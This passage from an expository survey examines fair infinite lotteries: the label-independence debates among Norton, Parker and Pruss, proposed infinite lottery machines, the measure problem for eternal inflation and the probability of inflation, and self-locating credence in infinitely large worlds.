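People who use probabilities give up label independence, while Norton gives up containment. He notes that containment also fails in ordinary probability theory, since a dart has probability zero both of hitting a given point and of hitting any countable set that includes it.

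He adds that containment cannot compare sets that do not overlap. Suppose we fill this gap by calling two non-overlapping sets equally likely if they match in size and their complements do too. The evens and the multiples of four are then each as likely as the set 3, 9, 15, 21, …. If "as likely as" works like equality, the evens and the multiples of four are equally likely, even though the evens contain the multiples of four.

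In *Comparative Infinite Lottery Logic* (2020), the philosopher Matthew Parker gives up completeness. He blames the conflict on treating chance as a value that each event has by itself. His theory contains only the relation "at most as likely as", and label independence means that a comparison between two sets stays true if one relabels both. The relabelling in the table turns the evens into the multiples of four and the multiples of four into the multiples of eight, so "multiples of four are less likely than evens" becomes "multiples of eight are less likely than multiples of four", which is also true.

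The drawback is that the evens and the odds are incomparable. Suppose they were equally likely. The relabelling that turns the evens into the multiples of four turns the odds into the numbers not divisible by four, so the multiples of four would be exactly as likely as all the other numbers. But by containment, the multiples of four are less likely than the evens, and the odds are less likely than the numbers not divisible by four. The multiples of four would therefore also be less likely than all the other numbers, which is a contradiction.

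Norton and Parker describe a bet that Parker uses to defend his choice. Suppose you can bet on an even number or on a multiple of four, at the same price. Whenever the second bet wins, the first wins too, and the first also wins on 2, 6, 10 and so on. Choosing the second would be irrational, yet Norton's equal chances give no reason to prefer the first. One could reply, following Easwaran, that we don't need a chance function to see that one set contains the other. Parker thinks this reply concedes too much, because if the advice on which bet to choose comes from looking at the sets, the chance function is nearly superfluous.

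His point is hard to answer for choices between nested sets, but most choices are not of that kind. The evens and the multiples of three, for example, share the multiples of six, and removing these leaves two disjoint infinite sets. Parker concedes that we have no well-motivated way of comparing such sets, and Vallentyne's comparisons did not extend to them either.

Pruss (2020), in *Label independence and lotteries*, shows that even a weak form of additivity conflicts with treating all labellings alike. He makes three main assumptions: a set and its relabelled version are equally likely; either a set or its complement is more likely than an impossible event; and if two non-overlapping events are each more likely than an impossible one, their union is more likely than at least one of them. Applying these assumptions to the evens and their two halves gives a contradiction, even if some sets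 are incomparable. The proof uses only relabellings that simple arithmetic can describe, so the contradiction does not depend on exotic ones.

Norton has to reject the assumption about joining events. Parker has to reject the first assumption, because swapping labels turns the evens into the odds and he calls the two incomparable. *Fair infinite lotteries qualitative probability and regularity* (2022) is more drastic, and argues from a weak comparative form of regularity that the idea of a fair infinite lottery is incoherent.

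### An order that comes with the tickets

Wenmackers objects that Norton has underspecified the lottery. He describes a countably infinite collection of tickets with equal chances, but doesn't say whether the tickets are the natural numbers, the natural numbers without 1, all the integers or all the fractions. Any numbering of a collection described only this way is arbitrary, and so is any limit that depends on the numbering. The original problem, however, concerns the natural numbers, which have their own order.

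She compares this to being told that a finite lottery is fair but not how many tickets it has. You could not work out a ticket's chance of winning, but you would try to find out the number of tickets, or spread your belief over the possibilities, rather than abandon probability theory. She concedes to Norton that such a model needs empirical support before anyone accepts it as the answer.

The comparison only partly succeeds. In any finite lottery, the chances depend on the number of tickets but never on their order. Norton can therefore agree that the natural numbers have an order and still hold that it has no effect on the chances, just like the position of the pockets on a roulette wheel. Wenmackers has shown that there is a natural choice of limiting family, but fairness alone does not require using it.

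### No peeking

If the tickets have no obvious order, someone has to choose one. The cosmologist Paul Steinhardt imagined a sack with infinitely many quarters and infinitely many pennies. If you lay them out by alternating quarters and pennies, half the coins seem to be quarters. If you lay out ten quarters for every penny, there seem to be ten times as many quarters as pennies. Steinhardt concluded that neither method is right and that there is no legitimate way to say which coin is more likely.

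Wenmackers agrees that neither method is right but denies that this rules out every method. Both of Steinhardt's methods require looking at a coin to see whether it is a quarter before deciding where it goes. Wenmackers proposes to ban such "peeking". The rule for choosing the next coin may depend on the coins already laid out, but not on the next coin's type. Drawing coins blindly, without putting any back, would be allowed. She relates the ban to the work of Richard von Mises and Alonzo Church on random sequences, in which a rule for picking out part of a sequence may use only the results so far.

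The test answers one version of the objection that the added structure is arbitrary. Someone can get any share of quarters by arranging the coins to produce it, but that doesn't show that all shares are equally good, just as a rigged poll doesn't show that all election forecasts are equally good. The test also explains why the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, … is suspicious, since it is built by checking whether each number is odd or even.

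It is less successful as a way of finding the right labelling, partly because looking at a related property can do the same damage. Someone who sorts the coins by weight never checks whether a coin is a quarter, but still separates quarters from pennies because quarters are heavier. Similarly, the limiting family made up almost entirely of squares gives the numbers 2, 5, 8, … probability 0, although building it involves no division by three.

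Blind drawing also depends on how the coins lie in the sack. If they lie in layers with ten quarters to every penny, someone drawing from the top down will find them in that ratio. If quarters and pennies alternate, they will find equal numbers. Someone equally likely to draw any coin, however deep, would avoid this dependence, but each draw would then be a fair infinite lottery. The ban on peeking therefore helps when the objects already have an arrangement or when some physical process samples them, but it cannot create an arrangement where there is none.

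### Machines that fail

The logic of a fair infinite lottery might not matter if no process could run one without favouring some tickets. In *How to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, Norton (2017) tried to design a process that could. He allowed supertasks, in which infinitely many actions finish in a finite time because each is faster than the last.

One design uses a flea that jumps along a row of cells. With 100 cells, it leaves the first with probability 99/100, the second with probability 98/99, and so on, so it is equally likely to stop in any cell. As the number of cells grows, the probability of leaving any given cell approaches 1. On an infinite row, the flea is certain to leave each cell it reaches, so it never stops.

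Another flea jumps left or right at random. Its possible positions spread out more and more evenly, but with probability 1 it keeps moving throughout the supertask and has no final position. A third design spins a pointer on a dial and counts the spin only if the pointer lands on a fraction, since the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …. The probability of landing on a fraction is zero.

Norton's preferred design was an infinite array of coins, all tossed at once. A row of n heads followed only by tails stands for the number n, and the first such row gives the winning number. Norton argued that the chance of finding such a row was undefined rather than zero. Pruss found a mistake in the argument, and *Correction to John D. Norton “How to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine”* (Norton and Pruss 2017) showed that the chance is zero. The probability that any given row stands for a number is zero,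 so by countable additivity the probability that at least one row does is also zero.

Pruss (2017) describes a variant in which every row happens to contain exactly one tails. This too has probability zero but is possible, and it would provide endless draws. A robot could announce the position of the tails in the first row, then move to the next row for the next draw.

Norton explains the general reason for these failures in *How NOT to build an infinite lottery machine* (2020). Suppose a machine uses coins, dice or pointers, and each winning number corresponds to a set of their results. As in the original proof against the lottery, these sets cannot have equal positive probabilities. If they all have probability zero, then the machine has probability zero of producing any number at all. The only remaining option is to use sets that have no defined probability.

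Such sets exist for the pointer. Group together all positions on the dial that differ by a fraction of a full turn, and choose one position from each group. Rotating the chosen set by every possible fraction gives a countable infinity of sets that cover the dial without overlapping, so every spin lands in exactly one. The sets differ only by rotation, so the pointer favours none of them. But the axiom of choice guarantees only that some way of choosing exists, and nobody can say which positions belong to which set. Even someone who could read the dial perfectly would not know the winning number. Finite additivity does not solve this problem, because it allows these sets to have a probability but does not determine which positions they contain.

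### A quantum lottery

After the correction, Norton and Pruss considered a quantum machine the most promising design. The simplest version appears in Norton's course notes, also titled *How to Build An Infinite Lottery Machine*. In quantum mechanics, a particle with an exact momentum has a completely indefinite position, and its wave spreads evenly over all space. The design divides space into equal numbered cells and puts a detector in each. When someone measures the particle's position, one detector goes off, and no cell has a better chance than any other.

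Quantum theory normally requires the probabilities of all positions to add up to 1, which is impossible for an even wave over infinite space. Norton discusses the same difficulty in a design that combines states with one photon, two photons, three photons and so on in equal proportions. He thinks one could relax this mathematical requirement, because the physical idea of measurement still makes sense. No change in the mathematics would solve the photon design's second problem, which is that its energy has no upper limit and would destroy any detector of limited size.

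As Norton and Pruss note, the quantum machine's basic process is already assumed to choose among infinitely many outcomes, so the machine does not show that a fair infinite lottery can be built from ordinary components. Norton accepts such idealisations. Before quantum theory, physics implied that coins and dice were not truly random, and probability theory flourished anyway by imagining ideal ones.

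Even a working machine would not settle the disagreement between Norton and Wenmackers. The cells lie next to one another in space, so Wenmackers could use growing blocks of neighbouring cells as a limiting family. If the cells are numbered in order, this would give the even-numbered cells probability 1/2. Norton could answer that the chance depends only on volume, and that the even-numbered cells and every fourth cell both have infinite volume.

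### The urn and the gods

Casper Storm Hansen proposed a machine that uses only fair finite draws. An urn starts with infinitely many numbered balls, and infinitely many gods take turns removing balls. *The supertask of an infinite lottery* (Kerkvliet, 2015) analyses a version in which god k acts at time 1/k, finds k + 1 balls in the urn and removes one at random. God 3 leaves three balls, god 2 leaves two, and god 1 leaves the winner. No god acts first, because infinitely many have acted before any moment after time 0.

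To make sure that each god finds the right number of balls, a backup rule requires any god who finds the wrong number to replace the contents with balls 1 to k. Since every earlier god follows the same rule, nobody should ever need it. Norton objects that a rule nobody uses cannot influence what happens. If the backup rule mentioned only even-numbered balls, the same reasoning would show that the urn contained only even balls at every moment after time 0, although no god had ever removed an odd one.

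Kerkvliet accepts the set-up and asks what it implies about the winner. A ball that is still in the urn when god k takes it survives the remaining draws with probability

k/(k + 1) × … × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/(k + 1).

This holds for every k, so each ball has zero probability of winning. Under countable additivity no ball could win, so Kerkvliet requires only finite additivity. He then proves that the instructions allow any probability from 0 to 1 for every set that is infinite and leaves out infinitely many numbers.

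His construction shows why. Suppose god k finds balls 1 to k + 1. The remaining draws amount to a fair lottery on those balls, and as k grows the probability of an even winner approaches 1/2. But the instructions specify only how many balls god k finds, so the balls could equally be the first k + 1 on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 6, 9, 11, …. The share of even numbers on this list stays close to 1/3, and the probability of an even winner then approaches 1/3. Each list is a limiting family, and the gods' instructions do not determine which one to use, even though every draw is fair.

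## Infinitely many universes: the measure problem in cosmology

Some cosmologists think that the universe contains infinitely many regions, each a universe in its own right. To test this idea, they need to know what share of these universes resembles ours. The answer depends on the order in which they count the universes, just as the share of even-numbered tickets in an infinite lottery depends on the order of the tickets. Cosmologists have not agreed on a way to count the universes, and they call this the measure problem.

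### Eternal inflation

According to the theory of inflation, which Alan Guth proposed in 1981, the early universe went through a brief period of extremely rapid expansion. A field called the inflaton drove this expansion and then decayed into ordinary matter. The decay depends on random quantum events, so it happens at different times in different places. Smeenk explains that many cosmologists expect inflation to be eternal because the regions still inflating grow faster than decay uses them up. Inflation therefore ends in one place after another but never everywhere. Each place where it ends becomes a "pocket universe", so eternal inflation produces infinitely many of them. The constants of physics may differ from one pocket universe to another.

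This variation could explain why the energy of empty space is more than 120 orders of magnitude smaller than physicists would expect. In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, Guth and Vanchurin (2011) note that if life forms mainly in pocket universes where this energy is very small, almost all living things will observe a very small value.

However, "almost all" is hard to define here. In an eternally inflating universe, in Guth's words, "anything that can happen will happen", and it will happen infinitely often. If pocket universes can either have or lack a property, then infinitely many have it and infinitely many lack it, so the fraction that have it is infinity divided by infinity.

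Knowing the physics of each pocket universe does not determine the missing fraction. Norton (2018) illustrates this in *Eternal inflation* with an array of tossed fair coins, one of which is "ours", though we don't know which. If the array is large but finite, about half the coins land heads, so the probability that ours does is about 1/2. If the array is infinite, infinitely many coins land heads and infinitely many land tails, and we can choose growing finite sets of coins in which the share of heads approaches any value we like.

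### Why pocket universes have no agreed order

In 2000, Guth compared pocket universes with the integers. Like several other authors, he used the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, in which two thirds of the entries are odd, to show that a fraction of an infinite set depends on where one cuts off the count.

The integers have a usual order, but Guth pointed out that observers disagree about the obvious counterpart for pocket universes, the order in which they form. In relativity, if light cannot travel between two events, some observers will find that the first happened earlier and others that the second did. A pocket universe expands to fill its future light cone, the region that light from its starting point could reach. No other pocket universe can form inside that region, so light from the formation of one cannot reach the formation of another. Observers can therefore disagree about which of any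 two pocket universes formed first.

Cosmologists can still choose a definition of "at the same time" for the whole of space and count everything that happens before some moment. But there are many such definitions, and Guth noted that they give different results.

### Why a short delay matters

The choice of cutoff matters more for pocket universes than for integers because the number of pocket universes grows exponentially. Suppose 2 pocket universes form at the first step, 4 at the second, 8 at the third and so on, and that half of each batch is type A and half is type B. Observers appear immediately in type A universes but one step late in type B universes. The table compares this exponential growth with steady growth, where one universe of each type forms at every step.

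| Last step counted | Doubling: A with observers | Doubling: B with observers | Steady: A with observers | Steady: B with observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 511 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 524,287 | 20 | 19 |

Under steady growth, the ratio of A to B approaches 1 to 1, because the delay affects only the latest universe. Under doubling, it approaches 2 to 1, because about half of all type B universes formed at the last step and have no observers yet, however late the cutoff. With doubling, a delay of ten steps would make the ratio 1,024 to 1.

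Suppose we redefine simultaneity so that step N for type A universes coincides with step N + 1 for type B universes. The ratio becomes 1 to 1, although nothing in any universe has changed. With the integers, a fixed shift does not change natural density. The list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, … changes the share of even numbers only because the odd numbers get further and further ahead of the even ones. Under exponential growth, a shift of one step is enough to change the ratio, because the boundary of the counted region never becomes a negligible part of it.

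### The main cutoffs

Guth and Vanchurin describe a general method called a global time cutoff. One starts with a finite region of space, follows the paths of freely moving particles from it into the future, and measures time along each path. One then counts the events of each kind that happen before a chosen time and takes the limit of the ratios between these counts as that time goes to infinity. Cosmologists expect the limiting ratios not to depend on the starting region, but the ratios depend heavily on how one measures time.

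**Proper time** is the time a clock carried along each path would show. With a cutoff at a fixed proper time, the most rapidly inflating regions dominate the count. Guth and Vanchurin estimate that the total volume may grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 10⁻³⁸ seconds. At that rate, universes that formed one second later are more numerous by a factor of e to the power 10³⁸, so nearly all universes before any cutoff are extremely young. Cosmologists call this the youngness bias.

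This bias leads to a false prediction about the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The radiation cools as a universe ages, and in ours it is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that under the proper-time cutoff, the probability of observing a temperature below 3 degrees is 10 to the power −10⁵⁶. If the cutoff were correct, observers should expect to find themselves in a younger, hotter universe than ours, so Guth and Vanchurin regard it as ruled out.

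**Scale-factor time** measures how much space has expanded. One unit of time passes whenever distances grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a region that inflates faster no longer grows by a larger factor per unit of time. The youngness bias remains but is very mild. At the present rate of expansion, distances in our universe grow by about 7% in a billion years and volumes by about 24%, so observers who appear a billion years later count about a fifth less. But Wenmackers reports that avoiding biases towards both young and old universes requires tuning one of the variables. The definition also needs an extra rule inside galaxies, where matter has stopped moving apart.

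**The causal-diamond measure** follows a single path instead of the whole growing volume. It counts only events that could receive a signal from the start of the path and send one to its end. If the expansion of space is accelerating, the region containing these events holds a finite amount of matter. A larger energy of empty space makes this region smaller, with fewer galaxies, so the measure gives more weight to small values of that energy. Exponential growth causes no youngness bias, because the measure does not depend on how many other universes are forming elsewhere.

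Norton compares following a single path to following one coin through its toss, where the probability of heads is 1/2 however many other coins there are. But a path passes through only some kinds of universe, and its starting point affects which ones it is likely to reach. Norton notes that measures based on single paths are therefore sensitive to initial conditions, which is why the physicist Sergei Winitzki prefers measures based on volume.

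The stationary measure compares universes at similar stages of their development instead of at the same global time. Its drawback is that the ratio depends on which stages are matched. In the doubling example, if the clock starts when observers appear, type B universes are counted for one extra step and the ratio is 1 to 1. If the clock starts when each universe forms, the ratio is still 2 to 1.

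The proper-time measure fails because it conflicts with observation, but observation does not single out one of the other three measures. If cosmologists choose a measure because it gives an acceptable value for one constant, that value does not support the measure, so they would have to test it on other constants.

### A coin toss and two naps

Global time cutoffs have a strange consequence even for an ordinary coin toss. In Guth and Vanchurin's thought experiment, a fair coin toss decides which of two people naps for a minute and which for an hour. Copies of this experiment take place throughout the multiverse, which consists of all the pocket universes and the inflating space between them. One of the sleepers wakes up without knowing how much time has passed. What is the probability that they had the short nap?

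The coin toss alone gives a probability of 1/2 that the nap was short. But suppose the multiverse doubles in size in the 59 minutes between the two awakenings. For any cutoff, the people who wake from short naps in time to be counted come from every experiment that began at least a minute before the cutoff, while those who wake from long naps come only from experiments that began at least an hour before it. The count therefore includes twice as many short naps as long ones, so the probability of a short nap is 2/3. In general, if the multiverse grows by a factor of Z in those 59 minutes, the probability is Z/(Z + 1).

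Now suppose that both people go back to sleep without learning the answer, and that each wakes again just over an hour after the toss. These second awakenings all come the same length of time after the toss, so the count includes equal numbers of people who had short and long naps. The probability is 1/2 again, although nobody has told the sleepers anything about the coin.

The physicists Raphael Bousso, Ben Freivogel, Stefan Leichenauer and Vladimir Rosenhaus concluded that the cutoff must be a real end of time. Half of the people who fall asleep are due for a short nap, but two thirds of those who wake up have had one. The physicists argued that these proportions can differ only if some of the sleepers never wake.

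An end of time would explain the numbers. About half of the people who take the long nap would reach the end of time before waking, while nearly everyone who takes the short nap would wake, so waking up would be evidence for the short nap. By the second awakening, everyone still present has survived for just over an hour, so the evidence no longer favours either nap.

Guth and Vanchurin reply that the argument works for finite groups but not for infinite ones. Suppose each experiment produces two reports, one by the heads sleeper, who takes the short nap, and one by the tails sleeper, who takes the long nap. In the order of writing, the reports are 1 (heads), 2 (tails), 3 (heads), 4 (tails) and so on. Each sleeper sends their report on waking, so the heads reports arrive sooner, and the order of arrival might be 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …. Both lists contain the same reports, but heads reports make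 up half of the first list and two thirds of the second.

They also answer the point that, for every cutoff, a fixed fraction of observers are still alive when it arrives. For any N, half of the integers from 1 to N are too large to double without exceeding N. N is only a device for taking a limit, so this does not mean that the integers end. Similarly, the laws of physics and an initial state define the whole multiverse before anyone introduces a cutoff.

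To check that the probabilities are consistent, Guth and Vanchurin turn them into bets. If the multiverse doubles in those 59 minutes, a sleeper breaks even by paying $1 after a short nap and receiving $2 after a long one, because twice as many short naps end before the cutoff. The experimenter, who stays awake, sees an even chance of receiving $1 after a minute or paying $2 after an hour. That looks like a bad bet unless she can invest the dollar and double it in 59 minutes. In general, such bets break even for both sides if the interest rate equals the growth rate of the multiverse.

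The same method seems to let people choose the laws of physics. Suppose an experiment is about to measure the mass of a particle, and two values are equally likely. You ask a friend to wake you after a minute if the result is the value you prefer and after an hour otherwise. If Z is large, you should be nearly certain on waking that the particle has the mass you wanted. But two hours after the measurement, equal numbers of your copies live with each value. Your favourable odds on waking come from the large number of copies who are still in the first hour of the experiment, not from any effect of the nap on the particle.

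With the scale-factor cutoff, the effect would be too small to notice, because space in our universe expands by only about two parts in a hundred trillion in 59 minutes. Guth and Vanchurin claim only that global time cutoffs are consistent, and they know of no physical mechanism that would make one of them correct. They grant that a real end of time would have an advantage, since it would leave a finite universe in which probabilities follow from counting. On their account, time need not end, but their reply gives a sleeper no reason to prefer the order in which reports arrive to the order in which people wrote them.

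### How likely was inflation?

Cosmologists also ask how likely inflation was to happen at all. Here the possibilities are different histories of a single universe, each a solution to Einstein's equations. In 1987 Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart defined a measure for the simplest histories, in which space is the same everywhere and contains a single field that can drive inflation. Their measure corresponds to the one physicists use to calculate probabilities for a box of gas, but its total over all these histories is infinite.

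*Measure and Probability in Cosmology* (Schiffrin and Wald, 2012) distinguishes three cases, which match those of the lottery. A property has probability 0 if the set of histories with it has finite measure, and probability 1 if the set of histories without it has finite measure. If both sets have infinite measure, the probability depends on the choice of limiting family.

Inflation belongs to the third case. Cosmologists measure it in e-folds, each of which multiplies distances by e, and they usually need about 60 to explain the universe we see. In 2008 Gibbons and Neil Turok calculated that the probability of at least N e-folds is roughly e⁻³ᴺ, or about 10⁻⁷⁸ for 60. Carroll and Tam (2010), in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, started from the same measure and found a probability of 0.99996.

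Schiffrin and Wald show how one measure can lead to both answers. The infinity arises because the size of space has no limit, so the natural remedy is to include only histories in which the volume of space is below some limit, and then raise that limit. But the volume changes over time, so someone has to choose the time at which the limit applies.

As a simplified example, suppose that half of the histories inflate, which multiplies their volume by 1,000, while the other half stay the same size. In both halves, the measure of the histories with an initial volume up to V is proportional to V. If we apply the limit V before inflation, half of the included histories inflate. If we apply it afterwards, an inflating history is included only if its initial volume was below V/1,000, so only 1 in 1,001 of the included histories inflates. Both fractions stay the same however large V is.

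In the real calculation, 60 e-folds multiply the volume by e¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁷⁸. Applying the limit early makes inflation almost certain, while applying it late makes it almost impossible. By a theorem of Joseph Liouville, the measure of any fixed set of histories does not change as the universe evolves, so the results differ because the two limits select different sets. Curiel (2014), in *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, likewise traces the disagreement to whether one looks at universes entering inflation or leaving it.

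Nearly all of the infinite measure belongs to universes in which space is almost perfectly flat. Gibbons and Turok treated the flattest universes as identical because no observation could tell them apart. Carroll and Tam object that this discards almost all the histories and may bias the result against inflation, which makes space flatter. They conclude that almost all universes are flat, so flatness needs no special explanation. Wenmackers reports that Carroll and Grant Remmen later replaced a faulty step in the method, but that the conclusion survived.

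Schiffrin and Wald do not say which limit is right, and the measure gives no reason to prefer either.

### Lumpy universes

Carroll and Tam doubt that their 0.99996 is physically relevant, because real universes are not perfectly smooth. They also considered universes with small ripples in density. Of those as smooth as ours was when it was tens of thousands of years old, they calculated what fraction had also been smooth enough much earlier for inflation to have taken place. For each ripple, only about 10⁻⁶⁶ of the possibilities were. With about a million independent ripples, the fraction is one in 10 to the power of 66 million.

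This calculation starts from ripples of limited size, so it compares finite quantities and needs no limiting family. In this it resembles Rényi's conditional probabilities, which are well defined even if the total measure is infinite. Carroll and Tam disagree with Gibbons and Turok only about the smooth universes, since they also find inflation extremely improbable for lumpy ones.

Schiffrin and Wald object to reasoning backwards in this way. Suppose you see a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water. In the vast majority of microscopic histories that could have led to this state, the ice formed spontaneously out of lukewarm water. Nobody believes this happened, because disorder tends to increase with time, so the real past was more orderly than a typical past. The early universe was also very orderly, so the rarity of smooth beginnings among all possible histories is poor evidence that ours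 wasn't smooth.

Schiffrin and Wald also doubt that the measure is relevant to probability in cosmology. It works for a box of gas because the gas has had time to move through its possible states, and a suitable system spends time in any set of states in proportion to the measure of that set. The universe has not had enough time to do this on large scales, and no system could do it if the total measure of its states were infinite. Using the measure anyway requires assuming that a "blindfolded creator" picked the initial conditions by throwing darts at a board, and they see no support for that assumption.

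Lumpy universes require further choices. One is the size below which ripples are ignored, but inflation stretches ripples, so one that is negligibly small before inflation can later be as large as the observable universe. Another is when a universe has to be nearly smooth. Ours was extremely smooth at first and now has galaxies, while most universes that would be nearly smooth today were very uneven early on.

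The difficulty is worse for the set of every possible shape of spacetime. The lottery at least has counting measure, but Curiel cites a theorem that no comparable measure exists on an infinite-dimensional space, such as the space of all possible spacetimes. The reason resembles the proof against the fair lottery. In infinitely many dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has room for infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4. If position makes no difference, all the small balls have the same measure. If the large ball has finite measure, that shared measure must be zero, because infinitely many equal positive measures would add up to infinity. But countably many such small balls can cover the whole space, which would then have measure zero too.

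### What to make of the disagreement

According to Wenmackers, by 2023 physicists had spent three decades looking for a suitable measure and had produced many candidates that give different results. The physicist Paul Steinhardt thinks this undermines inflation. With Anna Ijjas and Abraham Loeb, he argues that a theory in which every outcome happens infinitely often, with none preferred, cannot fail any observational test. Guth and many other cosmologists regard the measure problem as ordinary unfinished work. Tegmark has pointed out that it was also hard to define probabilities in the early days of statistical mechanics and quantum physics.

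That comparison gives some reason for hope, but physicists in both of those fields could repeat experiments and check the frequencies, whereas cosmologists can observe only one pocket universe.

Norton thinks both sides wrongly assume that uncertainty must be expressed as probabilities. In his view, if we have no reason to favour any pocket universe as ours, the logic of the infinite lottery applies, and relabelling the universes must not change any chance. One of his examples is the density parameter, which equals 1 if space is exactly flat. Suppose infinitely many pocket universes have a value between 0.9 and 1.1, and infinitely many have a value outside the wider range from 0.8 to 1.2. Then our universe is as likely to fall in the narrow range as in the wide one, so finding a value close to 1 does little to test the theory. Norton therefore agrees with Steinhardt that eternal inflation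 makes few useful predictions, but he regards this as a result of the correct logic, not as a breakdown of reasoning.

Wenmackers replies that Norton would first have to show that pocket universes have no natural labelling, and that the failure to find one so far doesn't prove this. She also thinks the fair lottery is something of a distraction in cosmology. Mathematicians have several consistent ways to model a fair draw from the integers, and those that give the even numbers a probability of about 1/2 rely on the order of the integers. But cosmologists lack a physical reason to match the universes with the integers in one way rather than another.

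One of her suggestions is to keep all the ways of slicing spacetime into moments and report the range of probabilities they give. This would avoid an arbitrary choice, but the range could be too wide to be useful. In the doubling example, moving one type's clock by k steps multiplies the ratio by 2ᵏ, so almost any ratio is possible unless the clocks are restricted.

Wenmackers also questions whether the pocket universes form a countable set, which matters because a uniform draw from an uncountable set can obey the standard axioms. However, if they occupy separate regions of one spacetime, they must be countable, because each region contains a point whose coordinates are all rational and there are only countably many such points.

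In 2015 Vanchurin avoided this obstacle by considering paths instead of regions. He built on a model in which eternal inflation is an infinite tree whose branches keep splitting. If every branch splits in two, each endless path is a sequence of left and right turns, which we can read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Taking each turn with probability 1/2 then amounts to drawing a number uniformly from that interval, and countable additivity holds. But the tree still has only countably many forks, so the original problem returns when we ask what share of them have some property.

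Smeenk argues that even if physicists found a single well-motivated measure and it gave a reasonable value for some constant, this would show only that our observations are compatible with a multiverse, without testing any particular multiverse theory in detail. The prediction would also rely on the assumption that we are typical observers, and its result would depend on which observers we include in the comparison.

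## Infinitely many observers: which one am I?

Physics can describe every observer in the universe without settling which of them you are. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when you are, rather than about what the world is like. Such beliefs matter even without pocket universes. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, points out that under standard Big Bang cosmology, a flat or open universe contains infinitely many planets if space has the simplest overall shape. If conditions also vary at random from place to place, infinitely many people are having exactly your present experiences.

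### Equal credence for equal evidence

Adam Elga proposed in 2004 that if two observers in the same world have indistinguishable experiences, you should consider yourself equally likely to be either one. Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) explains the principle with the case of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier awakening. Elga's principle implies that when O'Leary wakes, he should assign probability 1/2 to its being 1:00.

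Under Bostrom's broader self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, which may include people whose evidence differs from yours. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, prefer the narrowest class, that of observers who believe exactly what you believe about yourself and your surroundings. They argue that treating yourself as a random member of this class maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly.

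It is hard to do without some rule of this kind. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius 2016) gives an example in which you and 20 friends take all 21 rooms of a hotel. You can't remember whether you read that 20 of the rooms are red or that only one is, and you think these equally likely. If you then find that your own room is red, the probability that 20 rooms are red rises to 20/21. Learning only that somebody has a red room would not change the probability, because that was certain either way.

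### A fair lottery over oneself

Dividing credence equally among infinitely many observers amounts to a fair lottery over the natural numbers. In Weatherson's story, Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and marks each with a serial number in invisible ink. Elga's principle requires Morgan to consider every serial number equally likely to be hers. She must therefore give each number probability zero while being certain that she has one of them, which violates countable additivity.

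Dr Evil also makes the duplicates immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years and records the number of wipes on each right leg. Morgan now has two numbers, both fair draws. If Morgan learns either number, whatever it is, the other is almost certainly larger. This is the two-draw paradox again, and it violates conglomerability, a principle Weatherson finds more plausible than Elga's. He calls this good evidence against Elga's principle but not a refutation. Someone who already accepts de Finetti's lottery can accept Morgan's beliefs too, with the same drawbacks.

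The problem can arise even when an infinite population has probability zero. Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates and rolls again for both of them. If they escape, he makes two duplicates of each, and so on until he tortures a whole batch. Each Odysseus faces a roll with a 1/6 chance of torture. But the tortured batch is always larger than all the earlier batches combined, so the share tortured is always more than half (1 of 1, 2 of 3, 4 of 7 and so on).

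The process almost certainly stops, but each batch is twice as large as the one before and 5/6 as likely to be reached. The expected size of each batch is therefore 5/3 that of the one before, so the expected total is infinite. Under Elga's principle, each serial number again has probability zero.

### The dice hotel

Suppose infinitely many people stand in a queue, and each rolls a fair die without seeing the result. While they sleep, porters carry those who rolled a six to rooms 2, 4, 6, … and everyone else to rooms 1, 3, 5, …, both in queue order. With probability 1, infinitely many people rolled a six and infinitely many did not, so every room gets exactly one guest. You wake in a room and can't see its number. How likely is it that you rolled a six?

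| Group counted | People | Sixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6,000 in the queue | 6,000 | About 1,000 | 1/6 |
| Rooms 1 to 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1/2 |

The shares differ because the porters move people with sixes forward and most of the others back. The 1,000th person with a six stood at about place 6,000 and now has room 2,000. The 1,000th person without one stood at about place 1,200 and now has room 1,999.

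The argument for 1/6 is that you have learned nothing about your die. It had a 1/6 chance of landing six, and you were going to wake in a room whatever it showed. But in a finite hotel, waking in one of the alternating rooms could be evidence. If a million people out of six million rolled a six, the porters would run out of sixes after two million rooms, and knowing that you were in one of those rooms would raise your probability of having rolled a six to 1/2.

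Answering 1/6 becomes a problem when someone opens a door between rooms 1 and 2, between rooms 3 and 4, and so on. You and your neighbour know that exactly one of you rolled a six. If you both stay at 1/6, each of you gives the other a 5/6 chance of having rolled it, although you have the same evidence. In *A variant on my argument against probability in multiverse scenarios*, Pruss (2013) imagines an angel introducing an outsider to such a pair, Jennifer and Patricia. The outsider can't even give each of them 1/6, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

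A commenter in the discussion thread *Infinity, probability and disagreement* defends the neighbours with a finite case. Six people each roll a die, and exactly one gets a six. An angel then pairs each person who didn't roll a six with the one who did, and assigns that person a partner from the other five. Five of the six people therefore have a partner who rolled a six, so each person is right to assign probability 1/6 to having rolled a six and 5/6 to their partner having rolled one. But five people share the same partner, so partnership isn't mutual. The disagreement in the infinite hotel is strange because partnership there is mutual.

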